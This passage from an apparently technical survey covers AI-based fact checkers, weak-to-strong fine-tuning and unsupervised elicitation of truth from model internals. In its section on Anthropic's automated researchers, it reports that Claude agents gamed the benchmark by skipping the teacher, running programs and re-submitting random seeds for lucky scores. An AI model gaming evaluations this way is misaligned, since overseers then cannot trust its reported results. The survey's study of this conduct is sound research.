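The panel was still more accurate when all nine judges agreed. They did so on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall. A developer could train only on unanimous verdicts, but would lose two thirds of the items. All nine models would share the remaining errors, and the policy may well make them too.

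Judges that work differently can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models with three ordinary language models, which reason before they answer. All of them graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. The language models repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, and 86.5% of those made by the other. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half. The human graders may have followed unstated conventions that none of the models knew, which would also produce shared errors.

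### Why models can differ on open questions and agree on false claims

Tan and colleagues found that two models seldom give the same wrong answer, while most of the later studies found that models share many of their errors. The form of the question can explain much of the difference. An open question allows many wrong answers, and two models share an error only if they independently produce the same one. A yes-or-no question about a false claim already states the falsehood and has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong share the error.

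Suppose neither the policy nor the checker has learned an explorer's birth year, and each picks at random from the same 20 plausible years. They will pick the same year only 5% of the time. Now suppose the checker is instead shown the policy's answer, 1807, and asked whether it is correct. If the checker accepts 40% of plausible claims about facts it hasn't learned, it will approve the policy's guess eight times as often as it would have matched it.

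Multiple-choice questions fall between these cases, because the test supplies a few wrong answers. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong options on science questions more often than chance would predict. The models Kim and colleagues studied agreed less often on the leaderboard with more answer options per question, although the two leaderboards covered different models and questions.

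Gorbett and Jana's comparison is the most direct evidence because it used the same checkers and questions for both methods. Comparing the policy's answer with the checker's own worked much better than asking the checker for a verdict. But open questions don't remove all shared errors, because both models may state a misconception unprompted if it is common in training data.

### What this means for checking claims one by one

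RLAIF-V's yes-or-no questions encourage the checker to agree with a false detail. A developer could instead ask the checker an open question, such as "What time does the clock show?", and compare the reply with the claim, as MARCH does for numbers. Using a different model as the checker, which MARCH doesn't do, would make the two models less likely to misread the source in the same way.

Open questions produce fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, because a checker that lacks the relevant information will usually give an answer that doesn't match a true claim. In the earlier filtering example, 80 of a policy's 100 claims were true, and filtering by yes-or-no verdicts left 76 claims, 89.5% of them true. If the same checker answered open questions, its answers might match only 65% of the true claims but just 5% of the false ones. Filtering would then leave 53 claims, 98% of them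 true, but remove 28 true claims instead of 12.

In training, those rejections would teach the policy to leave out facts that the checker doesn't know. The developer could ask the checker each question several times and ignore its answers when they vary. The policy would then lose less detail, but it would get no feedback on most subjects the checker knows little about. Some claims are also hard to turn into open questions. "The street looks busy" has no single answer to compare, so a yes-or-no verdict may be the only practical check.

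Cross-model perplexity does not require a new question, but it would be risky as a reward. Gorbett and Jana note that it can penalize a correct answer for unfamiliar wording. A policy trained to lower this perplexity could therefore improve its score by copying the checker's phrasing. They tested the measure for detecting errors and for deciding when to consult a stronger model, but not for training a policy.

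## Fine-tuning a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

In the methods described so far, a checker judges what the policy writes. A weaker model can also label a fixed set of examples, and a stronger model then learns from those labels. Researchers usually call the weaker model the teacher and the stronger one the student. If the examples are claims labeled true or false, the student learns to check claims, and it may become better at this than its teacher.

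### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design in 2023. They split each dataset in half, trained a small model on correct labels for the first half, and had it label the second half. They then fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

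An image experiment in the same study illustrates performance gap recovered (PGR). The teacher, an old image classifier called AlexNet, correctly named the object in 56.6% of photographs. The student, which had learned from unlabeled images, reached 64.2% accuracy after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones.

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42

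A smaller student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58, because it reached only 63.7% even when trained on correct labels. So a higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student.

For language models, the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and largest student |
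| Best move in a chess puzzle | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
| Which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The students almost always outperformed their teachers, but PGR doesn't account for the student's score before fine-tuning. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

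Preference labels matter most for ordinary practice, because developers use them to train reward models. They also gave the poorest results, and Burns and colleagues list why as an open question.

### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label, even if the label is wrong. The confidence loss replaces that label with a mixture:

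target = (1 − α) · teacher's probability + α · student's own verdict

The method rounds the student's prediction to 1 or 0 and gives it a weight of α, which rises from 0 to at most 0.75 early in training. Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.9. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This is close to the student's 0.9, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student toward 0.3.

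The rounding uses a threshold that makes exactly half of each batch count as true. This suits the balanced datasets in the study, but 90% of a good policy's claims may be true, so a developer would have to estimate the right share first. The loss also strengthens the student's confident mistakes. When the student was small, this loss performed slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because a small student's verdicts are less reliable.

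### Why a student can surpass its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) attributes the improvement to two effects. The student can correct some of the teacher's wrong labels, and it can extend correct labels to examples that the teacher didn't label. Both effects require the student to represent the mislabeled or unlabeled examples as similar to many correctly labeled ones.

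Suppose a teacher labels 70% of claims correctly, with its errors scattered at random. The student's representation sorts the claims into groups of 15 that are all true or all false, and the student has to give each group a single label. If it learns the label the teacher used most often in each group, it will be about 95% accurate, because most of the teacher's labels are correct in about 95% of the groups. If the teacher instead mislabels entire groups, the student copies those errors and stays at 70%.

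Burns and colleagues tested both situations on SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained a simple classifier (the student) on a language model's internal features, using labels from another classifier (the teacher) that used only some of those features. The student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. When the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

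Real teachers fall between these extremes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller students did, even though all were trained to match the teacher's labels. A small model's mistakes may follow patterns that a large model doesn't represent.

It is less certain how well training on correct labels generalizes to harder cases. In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on average, but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before fine-tuning. Similarly, a teacher that labels only well-known facts correctly might do little to improve the student's judgment about obscure ones.

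### When the student copies the errors

When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose as it learned the task, then began to fall during the first pass through the data as it learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels.

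The student copies errors especially easily when they are tied to an obvious feature. When Burns and colleagues concentrated the wrong labels on the longest prompts, the student learned these errors much faster than it learned a real teacher's errors. In fact-checking, a teacher might tend to accept any claim containing a precise number, and the student could then learn to treat precision as a sign of truth.

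In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's opinion to every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. They worry that future models will be able to predict human errors just as easily, because they learn from so much human writing. A small language model's errors may be harder to imitate than human errors, in which case the paper's main results are too optimistic about human supervision.

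### What the student must already know

The usual explanation for these results is that weak labels mostly draw out knowledge the student already has. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 471 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot on preference labels from a model with about a billion parameters. Only the later snapshots surpassed this teacher, and their accuracy eventually leveled off, which Yao and colleagues attribute to errors in the labels. How well a simple classifier could identify the right answer from a snapshot's internal features predicted the snapshot's success better than pretraining loss did.

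*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) shows mathematically how a stronger student could learn from a weaker teacher's labels. In the paper's model, each task depends on one direction in the space of inputs. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search to a small region containing that direction, and the student learns from the teacher's labels where in the region it lies. The number of examples the student needs grows with s^(3/2), where s is the number of dimensions in the region, and doesn't depend on the size of the whole space.

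They also prove that this training on weak labels preserves what the student knows about other tasks, while standard fine-tuning on correct labels can erase it. The weak labels may not cause this difference, because the two procedures also use different inputs and transform the labels differently. The proofs cover two-layer networks, and the experiments use artificial data.

Burns and colleagues found some support for this in real language models. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal features with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy. This rose to 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. The weak labels had apparently made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal features, even where its outputs still followed the teacher.

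### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a teacher's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student learns the first part and filters out the second. For a simple kind of student that fits the labels as closely as its features allow,

teacher's error = learnable part + filtered part

student's error = learnable part + A

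where A is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student surpasses its teacher only if the filtered part is larger than A.

Suppose A is 1 and there are two possible teachers.

| | Learnable part | Filtered part | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Teacher 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Teacher 2 is more accurate, but its student is worse than the other teacher's and less accurate than Teacher 2 itself. Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data alone, however much there is, can't generally show which teacher to choose. A modest number of correct labels can be enough, because the developer only has to use them to compare the students.

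Their results apply to linear students and were tested only on artificial data, so they don't show how often the problem arises between language models. RLAIF-V may contain an example, since OmniLMM answered AMBER's questions more accurately than LLaVA-NeXT, but its feedback improved LLaVA 1.5 less. Similarity between teacher and student could explain both cases, because a student can more easily learn errors that resemble its own.

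### Deciding which labels to trust

If some of the teacher's labels are harmful, a developer can try to leave them out. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to predict whether the student will answer a question correctly, using science exam questions with known answers. When the classifier's score is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

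The student was Qwen-14B and the teachers were GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. Besides SciQ, the tests were BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA, which tests understanding of everyday situations. The table gives PGRs.

| Teacher | Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
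| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method did best in all six cases. With GPT-2 as the teacher on BoolQ, the confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own predictions, left the student less accurate than GPT-2.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the selective method also learned from correct answers to the exam questions. Its classifier worked almost as well on SciQ as one trained on SciQ itself, with an AUROC of 89% compared with 92%. On arithmetic word problems its AUROC was 48%, no better than guessing. A classifier trained on textbook facts may therefore be little use for judging whether the student knows very different material.

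In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) judge the teacher's labels instead. A small network reads the teacher's internal state at the end of its answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right, much like the probes that detected self-consistent errors. For factual questions, they trained the network on MMLU's exam questions and applied it to five other multiple-choice tests. They then fine-tuned the student on only the highest-scoring labels.

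The table compares these trusted labels with the same number of randomly chosen labels from the teacher and the same number of correct labels. All figures are the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before | Random labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
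| Facts | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Both students were far better than their teachers on the factual tests before training, and would already have had a PGR of about 0.8. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the student's own starting score. Training on random labels gave the OLMo student 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have given it, and training on trusted labels gave it 96%. The Qwen student got 87% even with random labels, so filtering mattered much less for it. Most of the gain in mathematics also came without filtering.

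In the Qwen chess experiment, the trusted labels worked better than correct ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter kept. Trained on those puzzles, the student scored 44.1% with the teacher's moves as labels and 43.6% with the official solutions. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, but difficulty alone didn't explain the gain for the largest students. The "correct labels" column isn't a true ceiling, because those labels belonged to a different selection of puzzles.

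Uzunoğlu and colleagues also repeated the process on chess, using each student as the next teacher. The final 14B model reached 48.2%. Each step needs correct labels to train a new trust function, so the process doesn't rely on weak supervision alone.

Filtering reduces coverage. When the researchers set a threshold meant to keep at most 10% wrong labels, only 16% of the examples passed. For factual claims, a filter like this would probably keep mostly well-known facts, where a strong student needs the least help. The trust functions also became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

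### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt to automate this research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR for a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Both were Qwen models, and they had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

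One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, combines the teacher's label with the student's own preference. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being the preferred one, while the teacher chooses reply B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the probability that A is preferred is

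(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.31 and the teacher's choice prevails. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then repeats the calculation with the improved student's predictions.

Results on other tasks were mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 on judging code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where it relied too much on the student's poor initial judgment.

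The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one skipped the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer. On code, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, and some kept trying new random seeds to find a lucky result, so the 0.97 may still be somewhat inflated.

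Wen and colleagues then tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers say the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model only for a one-letter choice, and suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective one, but the researchers' report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the agents' best method may not have been tested in production.

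### Labeling unfamiliar material

In most of these experiments, the teacher learned from the same kind of examples that it later labeled. A developer may not have correct labels for the material the student needs to learn, so the teacher may have to label material unlike its own training examples. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs altered in 19 ways, such as by adding noise or blur. For 11 of the 19 alterations, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than AlexNet.

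Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples that all the teachers label the same way, and then the weight given to each teacher is adjusted as the student trains. They report that RAVEN beat the best alternative by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. Their tests included teachers that had learned from Indian medical exam questions and then labeled American ones.

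RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without access to correct labels. This is consistent with Li and Cai, who show only that accuracy can be misleading. Many of the teachers Jeon and colleagues used were copies of one model trained from different random starting points, so they probably made similar kinds of errors. RAVEN also relies at first on agreement among the teachers, so it would treat a falsehood they all accept as an easy example.

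### From labels to factual writing

These experiments tested models on classification, multiple-choice questions, chess moves and preferences between replies. They did not count false statements in long answers. Direct evidence on hallucination comes mostly from methods in which a checker judges the answers of the model being trained, such as RLAIF-V and Tian and colleagues' work on biographies. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* compares another model's verdicts with an answer key. This comparison is closer to the weak-to-strong design, but it also used short answers.

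Some of the tasks are still relevant to factual grounding. BoolQ is the closest to grounding in a source, since the answer depends on a passage. With GPT-2 as the teacher, it had the lowest PGR of Lang and colleagues' three tests, and even the selective method recovered only 15% of the gap, compared with 41% when the stronger Qwen-1.8B was the teacher. Results were much better on SciQ and on Uzunoğlu and colleagues' factual tests, which are closer to recalling facts. The student had probably seen most of those facts in pretraining. Burns and colleagues consider this a weakness of their experiments as a model of superhuman AI, but it matches factual writing reasonably well, since a policy there also relies mostly on what it learned in pretraining.

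The most natural use of weak labels would be to train a better checker. Suppose a small checker has t = 0.85 and f = 0.40, for a balanced accuracy of 72.5%, and a copy of the policy trained on correct labels would reach 90%. The table shows how filtering by different checkers would help a policy whose claims are 80% true. The rates for the trained checkers are examples chosen to match each PGR.

| Checker | t | f | Balanced accuracy | True claims after filtering |
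|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checker | 0.85 | 0.40 | 72.5% | 89.5% |
| Policy copy, PGR of 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.375 | 74.3% | 90.2% |
| Policy copy, PGR of 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.275 | 81.3% | 92.9% |
| Policy copy, correct labels | 0.95 | 0.15 | 90.0% | 96.2% |

Weak labels would be worth using if checking claims resembles the language tasks in the original study, but they would add almost nothing if it resembles predicting preferences. The developer should also test the policy copy before any training, because it may already be better than the small checker. In the KLCF experiments, most of the trained checker's ability was present before training.

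Fine-tuning the policy to write the teacher's answers would be riskier than training a checker on the teacher's labels. If the teacher gives the wrong birth year for an obscure explorer, a student that doesn't know the right one has no basis for rejecting the label and may learn the wrong year as a fact. Training a checker on that label also does harm, but the checker can still learn from other examples to reject claims it can't confirm.

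## Drawing out what the stronger model already represents as true

If weak labels mostly draw out what the student already knows, its internal states may separate true statements from false ones. Supervision would then only have to identify that distinction, which might take a few labels on easy questions, or perhaps no labels.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know more facts than their answers show. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then measured how often different scores ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A probe of the model's internal states did better than any score based on its output probabilities. The average relative improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions,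 the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it in any of its 1,000 attempts, so training on verdicts alone can't use that knowledge.

However, the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers. The experiment is good evidence that the information is in the model, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it without labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

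Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use logic alone to find what a model represents as true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal state at the end of each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

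The probe converts each state into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The final probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, or 0.85 in this example. A probe with true and false reversed fits about equally well, so the researchers reported whichever direction was more accurate.

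Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The datasets mostly tested sentiment, topics, inference and common sense rather than recall of facts.

In one test, when the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS applied to the same model stayed above 82%. The model seemed to represent the right answers even while giving wrong ones, though Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered examples had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

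### Other features that pass the same test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth. For example, a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and the reverse for questions with an odd number, has a loss of zero. In practice, a probe finds whichever property is most prominent in the model's internal states.

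They demonstrated this on movie reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model still represented whether the review was positive or negative.

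A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction along which the paired states differ most and ignores consistency. Its predictions were similar to those of CCS, which suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that further logical requirements would solve the problem, because a model trained on internet text benefits from representing what various groups of people believe, and those beliefs are also largely consistent.

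### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement, that the labels should predict one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score on

α · Σ log P(label of example i | all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

where P is the model's own probability and α is a weight. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model considers most likely with the other labeled examples in its prompt, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

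Suppose the examples are four claims: the capital of Australia is Canberra, the capital of Australia is Sydney, the capital of Canada is Ottawa, and the capital of Canada is Toronto. Accepting Canberra and Toronto is logically consistent, but neither label makes the other more likely. Accepting Canberra and Ottawa is more coherent, because both are capitals. Accepting Sydney and Toronto is also coherent, because each is its country's largest city. Only the word "capital" in the claims favors the correct pair.

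The table compares the accuracy of Llama models given ICM's labels with that of the same models given other labels, and with CCS.

| Task | CCS | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K (checking arithmetic solutions) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca (choosing the better reply) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human labels) |
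| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | – | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

Human annotators scored only 60% on the blog posts, so their labels would have been a poor guide to what the model could do. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

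ICM was also tested on a task designed to be impossible for it. The model had to choose the better of two poems, and the poem labeled better was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because neither the task description nor the model's idea of a good poem indicated that preference. A developer's private rules about grounding would pose the same problem. For instance, if the developer counts a rounded figure as unsupported, coherence among the labels won't reveal that rule.

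### How much of the result comes from coherence

Much simpler methods do nearly as well on these tasks. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed 53 to 93% of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labeled ones, presumably because the examples made the task clear. Using the model's own predictions as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100% of the gap.

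They also found problems with two of ICM's most impressive results. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the true labels to decide which answers had to receive the same verdict. One question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and London and Saint Petersburg are both wrong answers. A model that recognizes London as a capital would have to reject Saint Petersburg too, whether or not it knew that answer was wrong. With a better-formatted prompt, the model was already about 75% accurate on the blog posts without any examples. The model did have an ability that the annotators lacked, but ICM may have added little.

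When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. When they increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy rose about 10 points with correct labels but mostly didn't improve with the simple unsupervised methods. This is probably because large amounts of correct data teach a model new things.

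*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats ICM and several related methods as searches for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. According to the paper, such a search succeeds if the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. If the model assigns a popular falsehood a higher probability than the truth, a better search will only find the falsehood more reliably.

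### Training on easy questions

A developer who can verify some claims can use those to identify the right distinction. In easy-to-hard generalization, the model trains on correct labels for easy questions and then has to answer hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measure success by the supervision gap recovered:

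(trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

All three scores are for hard questions. Unlike the performance gap recovered, this measure starts from the strong model's own untrained score. On science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, training on easy data usually recovered 70 to 100% of the gap. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is for people.

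Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked questions by how thousands of models had performed on them, divided each dataset into ten levels and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighboring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. Their rankings were only weakly related to human measures of difficulty such as school grade. Many of the questions that Hase and colleagues called hard may therefore have been easy for the models, although easy data also worked well when that study used its one model-based measure of difficulty.

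The ability to check answers may transfer from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to write them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used labeled solutions for easier competition math problems but only the questions for harder ones. According to Kordi and colleagues, its results show that reward models can generalize to the harder problems even when models trained to write solutions may not. This would favor training a checker on easy factual claims so that it could judge more obscure ones that the model has also learned.

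### When another feature is more prominent than truth

Most tests of these methods use favorable data, with equal numbers of true and false examples and a clear answer to every question. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and an easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 models. They also tested a method that, like ICM, reuses the model's predictions as examples but needs less compute. They did not test ICM itself.

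In the first test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to an arithmetic problem. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

Political leaning is a naturally occurring feature that competes with accuracy in LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers used uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's predictions still matched political leaning better than accuracy.

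For factual grounding, the feature that competes with truth is often common belief. Suppose common belief is right about 97 of 100 claims and wrong about 3. A checker that has learned to track common belief gives the same verdicts as one that has learned to track truth on all but those 3 claims, and its verdicts can be just as consistent. Comparing the two checkers against labels for well-known, uncontroversial facts won't reveal the difference. Training the policy on the common-belief checker's verdicts would reward it for repeating the 3 misconceptions.

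Farquhar and colleagues got more accurate probes from Chinchilla on TruthfulQA when they prompted it for literal answers free of common myths. The effect was less consistent on other models, and without labels a developer wouldn't know which prompt had worked best.

### When nearly all the claims are true

CCS works best with a balanced set of examples, but a good policy's claims are mostly true. Suppose the part of the internal state that represents truth is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. CCS subtracts the average of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. In a balanced set, both averages are zero, and the "Yes" and "No" versions of a claim differ by +2 if the claim is true and −2 if it is false. If 95% of the claims are true, the averages are +0.9 and −0.9, and after subtraction the difference is only +0.2 for a true claim and −3.8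 for a false one. Most claims then look almost undecided, so a feature that divides them more evenly can achieve a lower loss. If every claim is true, the difference is zero.

The experiments only partly support this. On arithmetic solutions, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training examples were correct, as expected. When all the examples were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data, which the calculation doesn't explain.

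A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a malicious program. When 99 or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 75%. The easy-to-hard probe, trained only on simple number comparisons, reached 87% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one. In factual training, a separate set of easy claims, balanced between true and false, might similarly be more useful than thousands of the policy's own mostly true claims.

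### When the model can't know the answer

Canavan and colleagues also mixed arithmetic solutions with political value judgments, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and uncertain about the politics. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from variation among the arithmetic solutions. This share would be 50% if the two kinds of claims had identical scores and would approach 100% if the method were uncertain only about the politics. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some ranked the arithmetic solutions with AUROCs above 80%.

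The low scores had different causes. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that some methods learned to tell mathematics from politics. The method that reuses its own predictions classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

A model that never learned an explorer's birth year has no stored answer for Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to find. It should be uncertain, but CCS discourages this because assigning a probability of 0.5 to both a claim and its negation gives a loss of 0.25, while a confident, consistent guess gives a loss near zero. If a developer used such a checker in training, its guesses would reward some invented dates and penalize some correct ones. Letting the checker abstain would help, but someone would first have to find out which claims the model can't judge.

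### Ensembles and combined methods

Truth may be one of the model's less prominent features, so Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on easy labeled questions. They also trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels.

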